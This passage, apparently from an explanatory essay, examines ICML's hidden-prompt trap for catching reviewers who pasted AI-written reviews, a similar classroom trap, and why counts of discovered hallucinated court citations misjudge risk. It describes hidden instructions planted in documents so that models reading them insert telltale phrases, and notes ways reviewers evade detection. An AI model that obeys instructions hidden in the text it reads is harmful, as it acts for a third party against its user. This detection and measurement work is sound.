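possible pairs, so a reviewer writing unaided would almost never produce the right pair by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review, across all those covered by the ban, at 0.0001. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

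The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their "reciprocal" reviewers had broken this promise. A reciprocal reviewer for a paper reviews other submissions so that the conference will consider that paper. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for the rejected papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

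The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference, which implies a total of around 80,000. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed AI help, so more than 1% of the reviews written under the ban must have broken it. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the number of reviews written under the ban, so nobody outside the conference can calculate the exact share.

The test also missed some violations. In trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. At an 80% rate, the 795 detected reviews would correspond to about 1,000 copied from a model, not counting those by reviewers who reworded the output or removed the phrases. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could have broken the rule without being caught.

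#### What a flagged review proves

A flag is excellent evidence that the reviewer used a model and good evidence that they copied its words, but weaker evidence that they did not read the result. The organisers wanted the phrases to be subtle, so a reviewer could read the whole review, agree with it and see nothing odd. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews, so the test also does not measure whether reviewers accepted the model's errors.

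Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. Some of the others may have edited their remaining reviews enough to avoid detection, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers copied when they were pressed for time and wrote the rest themselves.

Scientists disagree about whether such traps are worthwhile. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" in which reviewers take the blame for wider faults in peer review. Shah, who led the ICML test, replies that the method is workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Both could be right, since a trap can identify people who broke a promise without improving the remaining reviews.

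#### The same trap in a classroom

A teacher can hide an instruction in white text in an assignment on the French Revolution, asking chatbots to mention a pineapple in the essay. A student who hands in an essay that mentions a pineapple has probably not read it. Such an absurd word is better evidence of unread copying than ICML's subtle phrases, but it is also easier for students to notice and delete.

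False accusations are a greater risk here than at ICML. A blind student's screen reader may read the hidden line aloud, and the student may reasonably treat it as part of the assignment. A teacher who chooses a less absurd phrase so that it is harder to spot will find it in some honest essays. If one in 100 honest essays would contain it, a course with 200 honest students would produce about two false flags. Teachers could reduce this risk by drawing random phrases for each student and asking the student about any match.

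### The cases nobody finds

Court databases and collections of embarrassing papers contain only copying that left a visible error which somebody noticed and recorded. The number of discovered cases is the product of three quantities:

discovered cases = unchecked pastes × share with a visible error × share of those errors found

Very different situations can produce the same count. These are imaginary figures for court filings:

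| Unchecked pastes | Share with an invented case | Share of those found | Discovered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 20% | 2,000 |
| 200,000 | 10% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 5% | 2% | 2,000 |

The last column alone does not show whether unchecked pasting was a hundred times more common in the last row than in the first, or whether half of all pastes or one in 20 contained an invented case.

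The share of US court cases with documented AI hallucinations does not show how risky it is for a lawyer to paste AI output into a brief without reading it. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. Charlotin also thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. But most of the 40 million may have involved no AI, and the 955 include only the errors that someone caught. The ratio measures how often such errors are caught in US court cases, which is useful to a court administrator.

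Direct tests of models come closer to that risk. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave several models about 100 legal drafting prompts and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. If each citation carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one invented case in a brief with 20 citations would be

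1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 74%

The true chance is probably lower, because invented citations are likely to cluster in difficult briefs. It will also differ for newer models and for tools that search a legal database. Even so, the gap between 74% and one in 41,000 shows that the number of discovered cases is a poor measure of the risk of pasting AI output once without checking it.

Opposing lawyers and judges do not catch every invented case. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the opposing lawyers had also missed the invented cases, and the court criticised them for it. In a bankruptcy case a few weeks later, opposing lawyers noticed invented cases in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it, which then reported the mistake to the court. If that party had quietly replaced the motion instead, there might have been no ruling to record.

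Many errors are not obvious, like the mistakes in the drafts that physicians sent to patients unedited. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and others write for Wikipedia, looked for such errors in articles by its participants that an AI detector had flagged. Its 2025 review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, found invented sources in only 7% of these articles, but more than two thirds contained claims that did not appear in the real sources they cited.

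Wiki Education did not check a similar set of human-written articles, some of which would presumably have failed too. The detector may also have flagged some articles that people wrote themselves. Still, a search for invented sources would have missed most of the faulty articles. In its 2026 follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, Wiki Education says it now uses the detector to find text that probably needs checking, not to catch people cheating.

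To estimate how often errors reach court, researchers would need to take a random sample of filings, including ones nobody had complained about, look up every citation and read the cited cases. To estimate the risk of pasting AI output without reading it, they would also need to know which filings contained AI output and which of those a person had checked before filing.
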